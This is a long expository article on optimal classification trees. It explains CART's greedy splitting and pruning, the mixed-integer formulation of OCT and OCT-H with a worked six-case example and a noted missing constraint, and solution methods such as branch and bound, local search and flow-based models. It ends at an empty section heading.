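# Optimal classification trees: how they are trained, how far they can be read, and how they are used to explain other models

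## Classification trees and the usual way of growing them

A classification tree assigns a case to a class through a short sequence of tests. Hospitals can use one to sort patients by risk, and banks can use one to identify loan applicants who are likely to default. The usual methods build the tree from the top down, choosing one test at a time. An optimal classification tree (OCT) has the same form, but a computer chooses all of its tests together by solving a single optimization problem. Dimitris Bertsimas and Jack Dunn introduced OCT in 2017 as an alternative to CART (Classification and Regression Trees), the standard top-down method since the 1980s. The case for OCT rests largely on CART's flaws, which are easiest to see in a small example.

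### A tree for cardiac arrest

*An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines* (Therneau and Atkinson, 2023), the manual for a free program that implements much of CART, begins with an example of 168 cardiac-arrest patients. Paramedics revived 24 in the field and could not revive the other 144. The aim is to predict which patients paramedics can revive, using fourteen facts known around the time the paramedics arrive, such as age, sex and the time from attack to first care. Each fact is called a feature. The outcome is called the label, and its possible values, here "revived" and "not revived", are called classes.

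The finished tree uses three of the fourteen features. At the top, or root, is a test of the patient's initial heart rhythm. Patients in ventricular fibrillation or tachycardia, two fast abnormal rhythms, go one way and everyone else goes the other. A second test follows on each side:

| Initial rhythm | Second test | Revived | Not revived | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibrillation or tachycardia | Defibrillation: improved | 20 | 5 | Revived |
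| Fibrillation or tachycardia | Defibrillation: no change or worse | 2 | 8 | Not revived |
| Any other | Drugs: improved | 2 | 31 | Not revived |
| Any other | Drugs: no change or worse | 0 | 100 | Not revived |

Each node in the tree is either a split, which applies a test, or a leaf, where testing ends. A leaf predicts the majority class among the patients who ended up there. Depth is the largest number of splits on any path from the root to a leaf, so this tree has depth 2. A tree of depth D has at most 2^D leaves. To classify a new patient, we follow the tests from the root to a leaf. For example, a patient with tachycardia who improves after defibrillation reaches the leaf that predicts revival. The tree misclassifies 9 of the 168 patients (5 + 2 + 2), while predicting "not revived" for everyone would misclassify 24.

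Anyone can trace that path and see why the model made its prediction, which is what makes a model readable. A black box is a model whose route from input to output a person cannot follow, such as a neural network with millions of internal numbers or a vote among hundreds of trees. Some researchers fit a small tree to a black box's outputs and read the tree instead, so the quality of small trees matters even to people who would never deploy one. van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, count decision trees as comprehensible only "provided the trees are small". *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree*, a column from the American Mathematical Society, describes a famous early tree that easily met this condition. Researchers at the University of California's medical center in San Diego recorded 19 facts about each of 215 heart-attack patients, and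 the inventors of CART later used these records to build a tree with only three questions, about blood pressure, age and a fast heartbeat. It predicted who would die within 30 days more accurately than any other test then known.

### How CART chooses a split

Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone set out CART in a 1984 book. The method starts with all the cases at the root and considers every test of the form "is this feature at most this value?". Only values that occur in the data need to be tried, so there are at most as many tests as cases times features. For the cardiac patients that gives 168 × 14 = 2,352, few enough for a computer to try them all.

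To compare the candidates CART needs a score, and the usual one is Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the classes at a node are. If a share p₁ of the cases belongs to the first class, p₂ to the second and so on, then

G = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²).

Gini impurity is the chance of a mistake if one draws a case at random from a node and labels it with the class of a second case drawn at random from the same node. It is zero when all the cases share a class. With two classes, its maximum is 0.5, which occurs when the classes are equally common.

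At the root of the cardiac tree one patient in seven revived, so G = 1 − (1/7)² − (6/7)² ≈ 0.245. The rhythm test sends 35 patients one way, 22 of them revived, and their impurity is 1 − (22/35)² − (13/35)² ≈ 0.467. The other 133 patients, with only 2 revived, have an impurity of about 0.030. Weighting each group by its size gives

(35/168) × 0.467 + (133/168) × 0.030 ≈ 0.121.

The split therefore lowers impurity by about 0.124. The whole gain comes from the larger group, which is nearly pure, because the smaller group is more mixed than the root was. CART makes this calculation for every candidate split, keeps the one with the largest decrease, and repeats the process inside each of the two new groups.

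Splits are not chosen by counting mistakes, even though mistakes are what the user cares about, because a useful split often leaves the count unchanged. Therneau and Atkinson imagine a node where 80% of the cases belong to one class, and a split that produces one group with 54% of that class and another with 100%. Both groups have the same majority class, so the predictions do not change and the error stays at 20%. Gini impurity falls from 0.32 to about 0.22 because the split has isolated a pure group. Similarly, the drug test in the cardiac tree corrects no mistakes but separates out 100 patients, none of whom revived.

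A greedy procedure takes the best immediate step each time and never goes back. CART is greedy and very fast. Van der Linden and colleagues describe it as sorting the values of each feature and then scanning them once for each layer of the tree.

### When to stop, and how to prune

Splitting can go on until every leaf is pure, or until the groups reach a minimum size, which was five for the cardiac data. Such a tree is nearly always too big. In the classic dataset of 150 irises that AMS uses, two tests on the petals classify 96% of the flowers correctly. Classifying the rest correctly takes extra splits where two species overlap, and those splits fit chance patterns in this sample. Fitting such patterns is called overfitting, and it makes a model predict worse on new cases.

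Guarding against overfitting requires holding some data back from training. A method builds the tree from the training data. Validation data are used to choose settings, such as the size of the tree. Test data are used only to estimate the finished tree's error on new cases.

One might stop growth early, at the first split whose gain falls below some threshold. Breiman and colleagues decided against this because a weak split sometimes opens the way to a strong one. They let the tree grow to full size and then cut branches off, which they called pruning. For a tree T with a share R(T) of its training cases misclassified and |T| leaves, they defined the cost

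R_α(T) = R(T) + α|T|,

where α, the complexity parameter, is the price of one more leaf. At α = 0 size costs nothing. As α rises, the cheapest tree shrinks, until only the root remains. Some later methods, OCT among them, charge α for each split instead. The choice of tree comes out the same, because a tree with two branches at every split always has exactly one more leaf than it has splits.

If every mistake in the cardiac tree counts equally, the drug test corrects none, so any positive α removes it. The defibrillation test reduces the mistakes from 15 to 9 and is worth keeping as long as α is below 6/168, or about 0.036. The rhythm test by itself reduces them from 24 to 15 and is removed once α exceeds 9/168, or about 0.054. Mistakes can also be given different weights. For the San Diego patients, Breiman and colleagues weighted missing someone at risk against a false alarm at 8 to 3.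 In the cardiac tree, the drug test would become useful if failing to spot a revivable patient counted more than 15.5 times as much as the opposite mistake.

CART chooses α by k-fold cross-validation, which provides validation data without permanently setting any cases aside. It divides the data into k equal parts, usually about ten. For each part in turn, it grows and prunes trees on the other k − 1 parts at a range of α values and counts the mistakes on the part left out. It then uses the α with the fewest total mistakes to build a final tree on all the data. Several values often do about equally well, and Therneau and Atkinson describe a common tie-breaker, which is to take the simplest tree whose estimated error is within one standard error of the lowest. In the cardiac example, cross-validation cut a tree of ten leaves down to four.

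Pruning searches for the lowest R_α only among trees that can be made by cutting branches off the tree already grown. If the root split was a poor choice, pruning can remove it along with everything beneath it, but cannot replace it with a better one.

### Where greedy growth fails

The standard demonstration is a rule called exclusive-or. There are two yes-or-no features, A and B, and the label is "yes" when exactly one of them is "yes". Take 400 cases, spread evenly:

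| A | B | Label | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 100 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 100 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 100 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 100 |

Half the labels are "yes", so at the root the error is 50% and the Gini impurity is 0.5. Splitting on A produces two groups of 200, each with 100 of each label, which leaves both the error and the impurity unchanged. Splitting on B gives the same result, so neither split improves CART's score. Yet a tree that tests A at the root and B on each side has four pure leaves and makes no mistakes.

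With only these two features, a greedy program could still find the answer. If it split on A despite the zero gain, B would then separate the classes perfectly. Growing the tree first and pruning it later is meant to allow for such cases. Irrelevant features undermine this approach because, in a finite sample, a feature unrelated to the label will usually be slightly associated with it by chance, and a greedy program will choose that tiny gain over none. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) gives a theorem about data of this kind, on which a greedy algorithm that maximizes the immediate drop in error splits on a noise feature at the root instead of either real one.

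More data helps surprisingly little. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) gives what it presents as the first formal proof of this effect, for a numerical version of exclusive-or hidden among many irrelevant features. Unless the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of features, a greedy tree captures only a small part of the pattern. Under the paper's bound, a tree grown on eight million cases with 101 features still has an expected squared error at least half as large as if it ignored the features altogether. Extra depth does not solve the problem either. According to *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* (2020), there are rules that a four-leaf tree computes exactly, but on which any method that splits by impurity may build a tree with on the order of 2^n leaves for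 n features (about a million for 20 features) before it does better than guessing.

Looking a little way ahead can be enough to avoid this problem. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) describes an algorithm that scores each possible first split by the accuracy of the greedy tree grown beneath it. On data built with decoy features, each weakly related to the label, a purely greedy method splits on the decoys and stays near 50% accuracy, while this algorithm classifies almost all the examples correctly.

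All of these are worst cases, constructed to defeat the greedy rule. *Uncovering Feature Interdependencies in High-Noise Environments with Stepwise Lookahead Decision Forests* (2020) points out that exclusive-or patterns do occur in real problems, for example in biology. But real features are seldom so perfectly balanced, and if A had even a modest relation to the label on its own, CART would be more likely to split on it. Van der Linden and colleagues remark that greedy trees perform remarkably well for such a simple method. The theorems show that the gap between a greedy tree and the best tree can be enormous, but experiments are needed to measure it on ordinary data.

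### Why the best whole tree seemed out of reach

The obvious remedy is to compare whole trees and keep the best one. Breiman and colleagues considered this in 1984 and judged it infeasible on the computers of the time for any dataset of reasonable size. The number of possible trees grows quickly with depth. With 2,352 candidate tests at each node, a full tree of depth 2 has three splits, which gives about 13 billion possible trees. A full tree of depth 3 has seven splits, which gives about 4 × 10²³. Greedy growth scores at most 2,352 candidates at each node before going to the next.

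There was also a theoretical reason for pessimism. Hyafil and Rivest (1976), in *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete*, had already proved that a problem in this family is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, give the example of Sudoku, which can be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method for any NP-hard problem or proved that none exists. According to Basu and Sabin's report, from late November 2026, the general question, known as P versus NP, is still open, and most computer scientists expect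 that quick methods do not exist.

Hyafil and Rivest's theorem concerns a slightly different problem from growing trees like the cardiac one, though it is often cited for such trees. In their problem, as *Approximating Optimal Decision Trees* (Adler and Heeringa, 2005) explains, the goal is to use a set of yes-or-no tests to identify each item in a set with the fewest tests on average. In classification, many cases share a label, and the aim is a small tree that gets the labels right. This problem is also hard, and it is harder to approximate. A simple greedy method for identifying items always comes within a factor of about ln(n) + 1 of the best possible average, where n is the number of items. Under standard assumptions about NP, researchers have ruled out any comparable guarantee for a fast method of finding the smallest tree consistent with a set of labels. Even deciding whether some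 tree of a given size or depth fits a dataset perfectly is NP-hard, as *Learning Small Decision Trees with Few Outliers* (2025) notes.

NP-hardness describes how the work grows in the worst case, and many problems of practical size may still be solvable. If the depth is fixed in advance, the number of possible trees grows only as a power of the number of candidate tests, the third power at depth 2 and the seventh at depth 3. Small trees are therefore the place to start, and a clever search can skip most of them. Siegfried Nijssen and Élisa Fromont had an exact method that worked only in limited cases by 2007, ten years before Bertsimas and Dunn's paper. According to van der Linden and colleagues, the first exact algorithms could handle a few hundred cases, and the best current ones handle hundreds of thousands.

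## The optimization problem that defines an optimal tree

OCT minimizes the same kind of cost as CART's pruning, but over all trees within certain limits. The user sets three numbers: the maximum depth D, the minimum number of training cases in a leaf, N_min, and the price of a split, α. The problem is then to

minimize R(T) + α · S(T)

over all trees T with depth at most D and at least N_min training cases in every leaf. As before, R(T) is the training error. S(T) is the number of splits.

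D and N_min are hard limits, while α is a penalty on tree size. One leaf of the cardiac tree holds only 10 patients, so setting N_min to 11 would rule that tree out however well it predicted. A high α would still allow the tree but favor smaller ones.

Any CART tree that satisfies the limits is one of the candidates, so the optimal tree never has a higher objective value on the training data than a CART tree with the same D, N_min and α.

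### Describing a tree with numbers

Bertsimas and Dunn formulated the problem as mixed-integer optimization (MIO) so that general-purpose software could solve it. In the kind of MIO they used, the objective and constraints are weighted sums of variables, some of which must be whole numbers. Here the whole-number variables represent answers to yes-or-no questions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The software needs a fixed list of variables, but nobody knows the shape of the best tree in advance.

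The model therefore starts from the largest tree allowed and represents smaller trees by switching off some of its splits. A full tree of depth D has 2^D − 1 places for splits and 2^D leaves, or 2^(D+1) − 1 nodes in all. If the nodes are numbered from the top, left to right, node t has children 2t and 2t + 1. At depth 2, nodes 1 to 3 are places for splits and nodes 4 to 7 are leaves.

Suppose there are p features, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Every place t for a split has these variables:

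- d_t is 1 if node t splits and 0 if it is switched off.
- a_jt is 1 if node t tests feature j and 0 otherwise.
- b_t is the threshold, which can be any number from 0 to 1.

A case goes left at node t if a_1t·x₁ + … + a_pt·x_p < b_t, and right otherwise. At most one of the a's is 1, so the sum is simply the value of the chosen feature. Three constraints keep the description consistent:

a_1t + … + a_pt = d_t

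0 ≤ b_t ≤ d_t

d_t ≤ d_parent(t)

A node that splits must test exactly one feature, while one that does not split has no feature and a threshold of 0. A node can split only if its parent does.

### Sending each case to the right leaf

For each training case i and leaf t, the variable z_it is 1 if the case ends up in that leaf. The z's for a case must add up to 1, so each case has exactly one leaf. The variable l_t is 1 if leaf t is in use. The constraint z_it ≤ l_t keeps cases out of unused leaves, and Σ_i z_it ≥ N_min · l_t ensures that each leaf in use has at least N_min cases.

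Further constraints must connect the leaves to the splits. A case can be in leaf t only if it passes the test at every node where the path from the root to t turns left and fails it at every node where the path turns right. These conditions should apply only when z_it = 1. The standard way to do this is to add a term to each inequality that is zero when z_it = 1 and otherwise ensures that the inequality holds.

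Write a_m·x_i for the weighted sum at node m for case i. For every node m where the path to leaf t turns right, the constraint is

a_m·x_i ≥ b_m − (1 − z_it).

If the case is in the leaf, the constraint requires its value to be at least the threshold. If not, the right-hand side is at most zero, and the constraint has no effect.

Left turns are harder because they need "strictly less than", and solvers accept only "less than or equal to". The model therefore adds a small margin ε_j to feature j:

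a_m·(x_i + ε) ≤ b_m + (1 + ε_max)(1 − z_it),

where ε is the list of margins and ε_max is the largest of them. (These two constraints follow the derivation in Bertsimas and Dunn's paper. The paper's summary of the complete model uses inconsistent indices.)

A solver works with limited precision and may treat a tiny margin as zero, so the margin should be as large as possible without ruling out a useful split. Bertsimas and Dunn set ε_j to the smallest gap between two different values of feature j in the training data. They did not prove that this was the largest safe choice, but Olde (2022) did in *Trying to improve optimal classification trees through boundary margin maximization*, a bachelor's thesis that set out to replicate their results. In an optimal tree, the threshold can move up to the smallest value among the cases going right without changing any case's path. Every case going left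 is then below the threshold by at least the smallest gap. With a larger margin, no threshold could separate the two closest values.

### Labels and mistakes

Let N_t be the number of cases in leaf t and N_kt the number of those cases in class k. Both are sums of z's. The variable c_kt is 1 if leaf t predicts class k, and the c's for a leaf add up to l_t, so a leaf in use predicts exactly one class.

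If leaf t predicts class k, its number of mistakes L_t is N_t − N_kt. With n training cases in all, the constraints for every class k are

L_t ≥ N_t − N_kt − n(1 − c_kt) and L_t ≥ 0.

For the predicted class, the last term of the first inequality disappears and L_t must be at least the number of cases from other classes. For every other class, subtracting n leaves the constraint with no effect. Because the solver minimizes mistakes, it lowers L_t to the true number of mistakes and chooses the majority class as the label. The published model also has an upper limit on L_t, which the objective makes unnecessary.

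The full objective is to minimize

(L_4 + … + L_7)/L̂ + α(d_1 + d_2 + d_3)

at depth 2, with correspondingly more terms at greater depths. L̂ is a baseline count from predicting the most common class for every case. Dividing by it stops a large dataset from drowning out the penalty. CART divides by the number of cases instead, so the same α can represent a different price in the two methods.

### Six cases worked by hand

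Take six training cases, three from class A and three from class B:

| Case | x₁ | x₂ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | A |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | A |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | B |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | A |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | B |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | B |

Let D = 2, N_min = 1 and α = 0.1. Neighboring values are 0.2 apart on both features, so both margins are 0.2. Predicting one class for everything misclassifies three of the six cases, so L̂ = 3.

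One optimal tree asks at the root whether x₁ < 0.4. If so, it predicts A. If not, it asks whether x₂ < 1.0 and predicts B for yes and A for no. The variables for its splits are:

| Node | d | a for x₁ | a for x₂ | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (root) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 (left) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (right) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

Node 2 is switched off, so its cases all continue to its right child, leaf 5. The leaves are as follows:

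| Leaf | l | Cases with z = 1 | Class A | Class B | Label | Mistakes L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1, 2 | 2 | 0 | A | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 3, 5, 6 | 0 | 3 | B | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | A | 0 |

Case 4 shows how the routing constraints work. Leaf 7 lies to the right of nodes 1 and 3, so putting case 4 there requires 0.6 ≥ 0.4 and 1.0 ≥ 1.0, and both hold. Leaf 6 lies to the left of node 3, so putting case 4 there would require 1.0 + 0.2 ≤ 1.0, which is false. Since case 4's z for leaf 6 is 0, the constraint becomes 1.2 ≤ 1.0 + 1.2, which holds.

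The tree makes no mistakes and has two splits, so its objective is 0/3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The best tree with one split makes one mistake, so its objective is 1/3 + 0.1 ≈ 0.43. With no splits, the objective is 3/3 = 1. The two-split tree is best as long as α is below 1/3. Between 1/3 and 2/3 a single split is best, and above 2/3 the tree with no splits is best.

Raising N_min to 2 also changes the answer. Leaf 7 holds only one case, so this tree is no longer allowed. Every permitted tree now makes at least one mistake, and the best choice at α = 0.1 is a single split on x₁.

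CART would also classify these six cases perfectly with two splits, so the example is too easy to reveal a difference between the methods. However, it shows a gap in the published model.

### A missing constraint

Bertsimas and Dunn intended every case at a switched-off node to go right. The strict test ensures this, because going left would require 0 < 0. But the solver's version multiplies the margin by a_m, which is zero at a switched-off node. The conditions for going left and right then become 0 ≤ 0 and 0 ≥ 0. Both are true, so a case can go either way.

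Olde noticed that this lets the solver assign cases to leaves without using any splits. In the example, it can switch off all three splits, put cases 1, 2 and 4 in leaf 4, and put cases 3, 5 and 6 in leaf 7. This solution satisfies every constraint as printed and has no mistakes and no splits, so its objective is 0 for any value of α. But it can't be used for prediction, because the tree has no test for assigning a new case to a leaf. The software used for the 2017 experiments presumably prevented this, because otherwise a solver that reached the optimum would have returned trees without splits.

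Olde fixes this by adding the constraint l_t ≤ d_m for every node m where the path to leaf t turns left. A leaf to the left of a switched-off node must then stay empty. In the example, leaf 4 must be empty because d_2 = 0. *Strong Optimal Classification Trees* (2021) avoids the problem by restating the model for yes-or-no features with a margin that doesn't depend on a_m. Going left at a switched-off node would then require 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible.

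### How the model grows

The example needs 45 yes-or-no variables, of which 24 are z's, one for each pairing of six cases with four leaves. In general there are n · 2^D of them. For 1,000 cases this comes to:

| Depth D | Leaves | Assignment variables | Routing constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 8,000 | 24,000 |
| 4 | 16 | 16,000 | 64,000 |

Each pair of case and leaf has D routing constraints, one for each turn on the path to the leaf. The number of integer variables grows exponentially with depth and linearly with the number of cases (Kapteyn and Willcox, *From Physics-Based Models to Predictive Digital Twins via Interpretable Machine Learning*, 2020).

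Far fewer variables describe the tree itself than assign cases to leaves. With 20 features, two classes and depth 4, there are 300 variables for the choice of feature, 15 for whether each node splits, 16 for which leaves are in use and 32 for their labels. That makes 363, compared with 16,000 for assigning cases. The splits and the data determine where every case goes, so the assignments involve no real choice. Later formulations exploit this. *Generalized Optimal Classification Trees* (Tu, Fan and Wu, 2026) merges identical cases, which reduces a sepsis dataset of about 110,000 records to 140, and *An Exact Junction-Tree Extended Formulation for Optimal Classification Trees* (Tu and Fan, 2026) uses no separate variables for each case.

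### Splits that combine features

Each test so far has used one feature, so every boundary between classes runs parallel to an axis. In the six cases, x₂ is greater than x₁ for every A and smaller for every B. The diagonal line x₂ = x₁ therefore separates the classes, although no single-feature split does.

OCT-H allows such lines by letting the weights a_jt be any numbers from −1 to 1, instead of only 0 or 1. The test is still a_t·x < b_t, but it now compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Its boundary is a line with two features, a plane with three, and a hyperplane (hence the H) with more. For the six cases, weights of ½ and −½ with a threshold of 0 give the test ½x₁ − ½x₂ < 0, which sends every A left and every B right.

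Multiplying the weights and the threshold by the same positive number does not change a test, so the model needs a scale. It requires

|a_1t| + … + |a_pt| ≤ d_t and −d_t ≤ b_t ≤ d_t.

Absolute values are not weighted sums, but an extra variable that must be at least a_jt and at least −a_jt can stand in for each of them. With this scale, a weighted sum and its threshold can differ by at most 2. That determines how large the switching terms in the routing constraints must be:

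a_m·x_i + μ ≤ b_m + (2 + μ)(1 − z_it) for left turns

a_m·x_i ≥ b_m − 2(1 − z_it) for right turns

The margin is now a small fixed number μ. The smallest gap in the data no longer works because the weighted sums of two different cases can be arbitrarily close. The drawback is that μ rules out any split that would pass too close to the cases on its left. But μ is not multiplied by a_m, so switched-off nodes send every case right, as intended.

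The penalty also has to change, because if it were α per split, a test that combined 14 features would be penalized no more than a test of one. Allowing another feature into a split can never raise the lowest achievable training error, so the objective would never favor leaving one out. This can lead to overfitting, because in p dimensions a single hyperplane can separate any p + 1 cases in general position, whatever their labels. OCT-H therefore has a binary variable s_jt for whether node t uses feature j. The constraint −s_jt ≤ a_jt ≤ s_jt forces the weight a_jt to zero when s_jt = 0, and the objective adds α for every s_jt that equals 1.

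Under this rule the diagonal split adds a penalty of 2α, the same as the two single-feature splits it replaces. Ordinary OCT uses one feature per split, so counting features gives the same total as counting splits. Kapteyn and Willcox note that OCT-H reduces to OCT when each split may use only one feature. They add that the model can limit the number of features in a split, allow only certain combinations or require whole-number weights, which may make the result easier to read.

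Alston and Hicks (2024), in *Optimal Mixed Integer Linear Optimization Trained Multivariate Classification Trees*, also allow splits on several features, but they count differently, aiming to maximize correct classifications and minimize the number of branching nodes. By that measure, the diagonal split is better than the two-split trees because it uses one branching node instead of two.

### What "optimal" means

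A tree is optimal if no other tree within the limits D and N_min has a lower value of the objective on the same training data. Whether a tree is optimal therefore depends on the data, the limits, the kind of split allowed and the value of α. Researchers have also used "optimal" to mean, for example, the shallowest tree that makes no training errors, and in Hyafil and Rivest's theorem it means the tree that needs the fewest tests on average.

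There may be several optimal trees. Dunn (2018), in his doctoral thesis *Optimal trees for prediction and prescription*, writes of finding "the single tree that best minimizes the training error", but for the six cases four different OCT trees tie at 0.2. They amount to two rules, each of which can start with either feature:

- Predict A if x₁ < 0.4 or x₂ ≥ 1.0, and B otherwise.
- Predict B if x₁ ≥ 0.8 or x₂ < 0.2, and A otherwise.

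Suppose a new case has x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.5. The upper rule predicts B and the lower one predicts A, so one of them is wrong about this case even though both are optimal.

A tree that is optimal on the training data is thus not guaranteed to do well on new data. This is unsurprising with only six cases, but even with more data, the solver's proof covers only the training data. The limits and the penalty are meant to discourage overfitting, and how well they do so has to be tested by experiment. The comparison with CART also holds only under equal limits, since an optimal tree of depth 2 can easily make more training errors than a greedy tree of depth 10.

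A different objective can select a different tree. Counting all mistakes equally makes little sense when one class is rare. Predicting "not revived" for every cardiac patient is right 86% of the time, yet it identifies none of the 24 people whom paramedics could revive. Tu and colleagues instead optimize measures such as the F1 score, which for a chosen class is

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of cases correctly assigned to the class, FP the number wrongly assigned to it and FN the number missed. With "revived" as the chosen class, predicting "not revived" for everyone scores 0. The cardiac tree has 20 true positives, 5 false positives and 4 misses, and scores 40/49, or about 0.82.

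An optimal tree is also not necessarily the most readable one. The objective counts splits but does not measure whether a doctor would find the tests meaningful or want them in that order. Among the four tied trees, those that express the same rule differ only in which feature comes first, which does not affect the objective.

A solver may not return the optimal tree that the definition describes. If it runs to completion, it proves that no tree within the limits scores better, and this proof is called a certificate of optimality. If it stops early, it returns the best tree found so far, which may or may not be optimal. According to van der Linden and colleagues, the 2017 method reached proven optima only for datasets of about 100 cases or trees of depth at most two.

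## How the tree is found in practice

For their 2017 experiments, Bertsimas and Dunn gave the model to a general-purpose solver, a program that accepts any mixed-integer optimization problem. The solver has to find the best tree and then prove that no better one exists, and the proof can take much longer than the search. Bertsimas and Dunn later dropped the proof to make the search faster. Other researchers kept the proof and designed exact methods that use the structure of trees.

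### Closing the gap between two bounds

While it runs, the solver keeps an upper and a lower bound on the optimal objective. The upper bound is the objective of the best tree found so far. The lower bound is a value that no permitted tree can have an objective below. When the two bounds are equal, the solver has proved that the best tree found is optimal.

The lower bound comes from an easier version of the problem, in which every yes-or-no variable may take any value from 0 to 1. Real trees are still among the solutions, so the minimum of this relaxed problem is never above the true optimum. It may be far below. For the six cases in the previous section, the best tree has an objective of 0.2. In the relaxed problem, the solver can switch off every split, send all six cases to leaf 7 and label that leaf half A and half B. For each class, the constraint on mistakes becomes

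L₇ ≥ 6 − 3 − 6 × (1 − ½) = 0.

A leaf with three cases of each class now counts as free of mistakes, and the objective is 0. This is useless as a lower bound because the objective can never be negative.

To raise the bound, the solver picks a variable with a fractional value and divides the problem in two. For example, leaf 7 must predict A in one part and must not in the other. The solver then solves the relaxed version of each part, and divides the part again if fractions remain. The lowest bound among the unfinished parts is the lower bound for the whole problem. The solver discards any part whose bound is at least as high as the upper bound, because that part cannot contain a better tree. This method is called branch and bound.

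Discarding parts early requires a good upper bound, and a solver that starts from nothing may take a while to find one. A warm start supplies a complete tree at the outset, such as one from CART. Bertsimas and Dunn showed the effect on Wine, a dataset of 178 wines, with trees of depth 2:

| | Optimal tree found after | Further time to prove it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a warm start | 270 s | 1,360 s | 1,630 s |
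| With a warm start | 105 s | 230 s | 335 s |

The warm start cut the total time to about a fifth. Even so, proving that a tree with at most three splits was optimal took more than two thirds of the time.

The solver did worse on larger problems. Bertsimas and Dunn state that most of the trees in their benchmark have no proof of optimality under their time limits. Van der Linden (2026) points out in *Optimal Decision Trees* that the solver often ran out of time even though most of these experiments used small datasets or shallow trees. Some of the unproven trees may well be optimal, since on Wine the solver found the best tree long before it finished the proof, but nobody can tell which ones without a proof.

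### Local search

Dunn developed a faster method in his 2018 thesis, and he and Bertsimas set it out at length in a book the following year. It became the basis of their software, which academics can use under a free license. The method is local search: it starts with a complete tree and improves one node at a time. According to Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Survival Trees*, one run goes as follows:

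1. Generate a random starting tree.
2. Visit its nodes in random order.
3. At a split, try deleting it, and try replacing its test with the best one for that position. At a leaf, try adding a split.
4. Calculate the objective of the whole tree after each trial change, and keep the change if the objective falls.
5. Keep visiting nodes in random order until no change at any node helps.

The result is a local optimum, meaning that no single change improves it. Unlike CART, local search can replace the root test once the splits below it are in place. It also takes little computation, because a change at one node affects only the cases that pass through it, and the program re-evaluates only the part of the tree below. Bertsimas and colleagues report that the method can handle millions of cases and thousands of features.

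A local optimum can still be a poor tree. For example, the exclusive-or data from the first section has 400 cases and two features, A and B. A single leaf makes 200 mistakes, as many as the baseline, so its objective is 1. The best tree has three splits and no mistakes, so with α = 0.1 its objective is 0.3. If the random starting tree has one split, on A, it also makes 200 mistakes, and its objective is 1.1.

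If the program visits the root first, it deletes the split, because that lowers the objective from 1.1 to 1. Adding either test back would raise the objective, so the run ends with a single leaf. If the program visits a leaf first, it adds a test of B there, which removes 100 mistakes and lowers the objective to 0.7. Adding a test of B at the other leaf then lowers it to 0.3. The same starting tree leads to the worst local optimum or to the best tree, depending on the order of the visits.

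The software repeats the local search from many random trees and keeps the best result. More starts make it more likely that at least one run reaches the true optimum, but they cannot prove that it has, because local search never calculates a lower bound. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore describe the results as "optimal or near-optimal". Studies that fit OCTs with this software report trees without proof that they are optimal.

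In *A Simulated Annealing Approach to Designing Optimal Decision Trees*, a thesis supervised by Bertsimas, Sujichantararat (2024) notes that the search isn't guaranteed to reach the global optimum unless there are more starts than local optima. Even that many starts would not guarantee it, since several can end at the same local optimum, and for real data nobody knows how many local optima there are. Sujichantararat proposes simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a change that makes the tree worse. In the exclusive-or example, the search would get past the single leaf by accepting a useless split on A. The difficulty is choosing how quickly to reduce the chance of accepting such changes.

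Local search could also try several changes at once. Harviainen, Sommer and Sorge (2025), in *Improving Decision Trees through the Lens of Parameterized Local Search*, studied how to choose a fixed number of changes of one kind, such as moving thresholds, to leave the fewest mistakes. They showed that this problem is also NP-complete in general, so local search cannot avoid the hardness of the original problem just by taking bigger steps.

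In *Optimal Survival Trees: A Dynamic Programming Approach*, Huisman, van der Linden and Demirović (2024) compared a local-search program with an exact one on trees that predict survival times, and found that the two performed similarly on new data. This indirectly suggests that local search loses little in practice, at least for trees of this kind. However, the exact program was faster, so giving up the proof of optimality saved no time.

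### A model with a tighter relaxation

Aghaei, Gómez and Vayanos kept the general-purpose solver and changed the model it solves. *Strong Optimal Classification Trees*, which requires yes-or-no features, treats each training case as one unit of flow that enters the tree at the root. At each split, the unit can continue only to the child that matches the case's answer, and it can leave through a leaf only if the leaf's label is correct. A unit therefore gets through exactly when the tree classifies its case correctly, so the solver looks for the tree with the largest total flow.

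This model has a tighter relaxation than the 2017 version because it doesn't need the large terms that switch constraints on and off. A leaf labeled half A and half B lets through only half of each unit of flow. With three cases of each class, the total flow is 3 out of 6, the same as for a leaf with a single label, so the half-and-half label no longer brings the bound down to 0.

The flow model also lets the solver work with a smaller problem. A cut is a set of connections whose removal separates the network's entrance from its exit. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the most that can flow through the network equals the smallest capacity of any cut. Using Benders decomposition, the solver can therefore start with few constraints on the flow. It adds the constraint for a cut only when its current solution gives a case more flow than that cut allows, and then solves again.

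Van der Linden confirms that the flow model scales better than earlier models, but finds that methods based on general solvers, including this one, are often limited to a few hundred cases and shallow trees. Their advantage is flexibility, since a user can add a requirement, such as equal treatment of two groups, as a constraint.

### Solving each subtree separately

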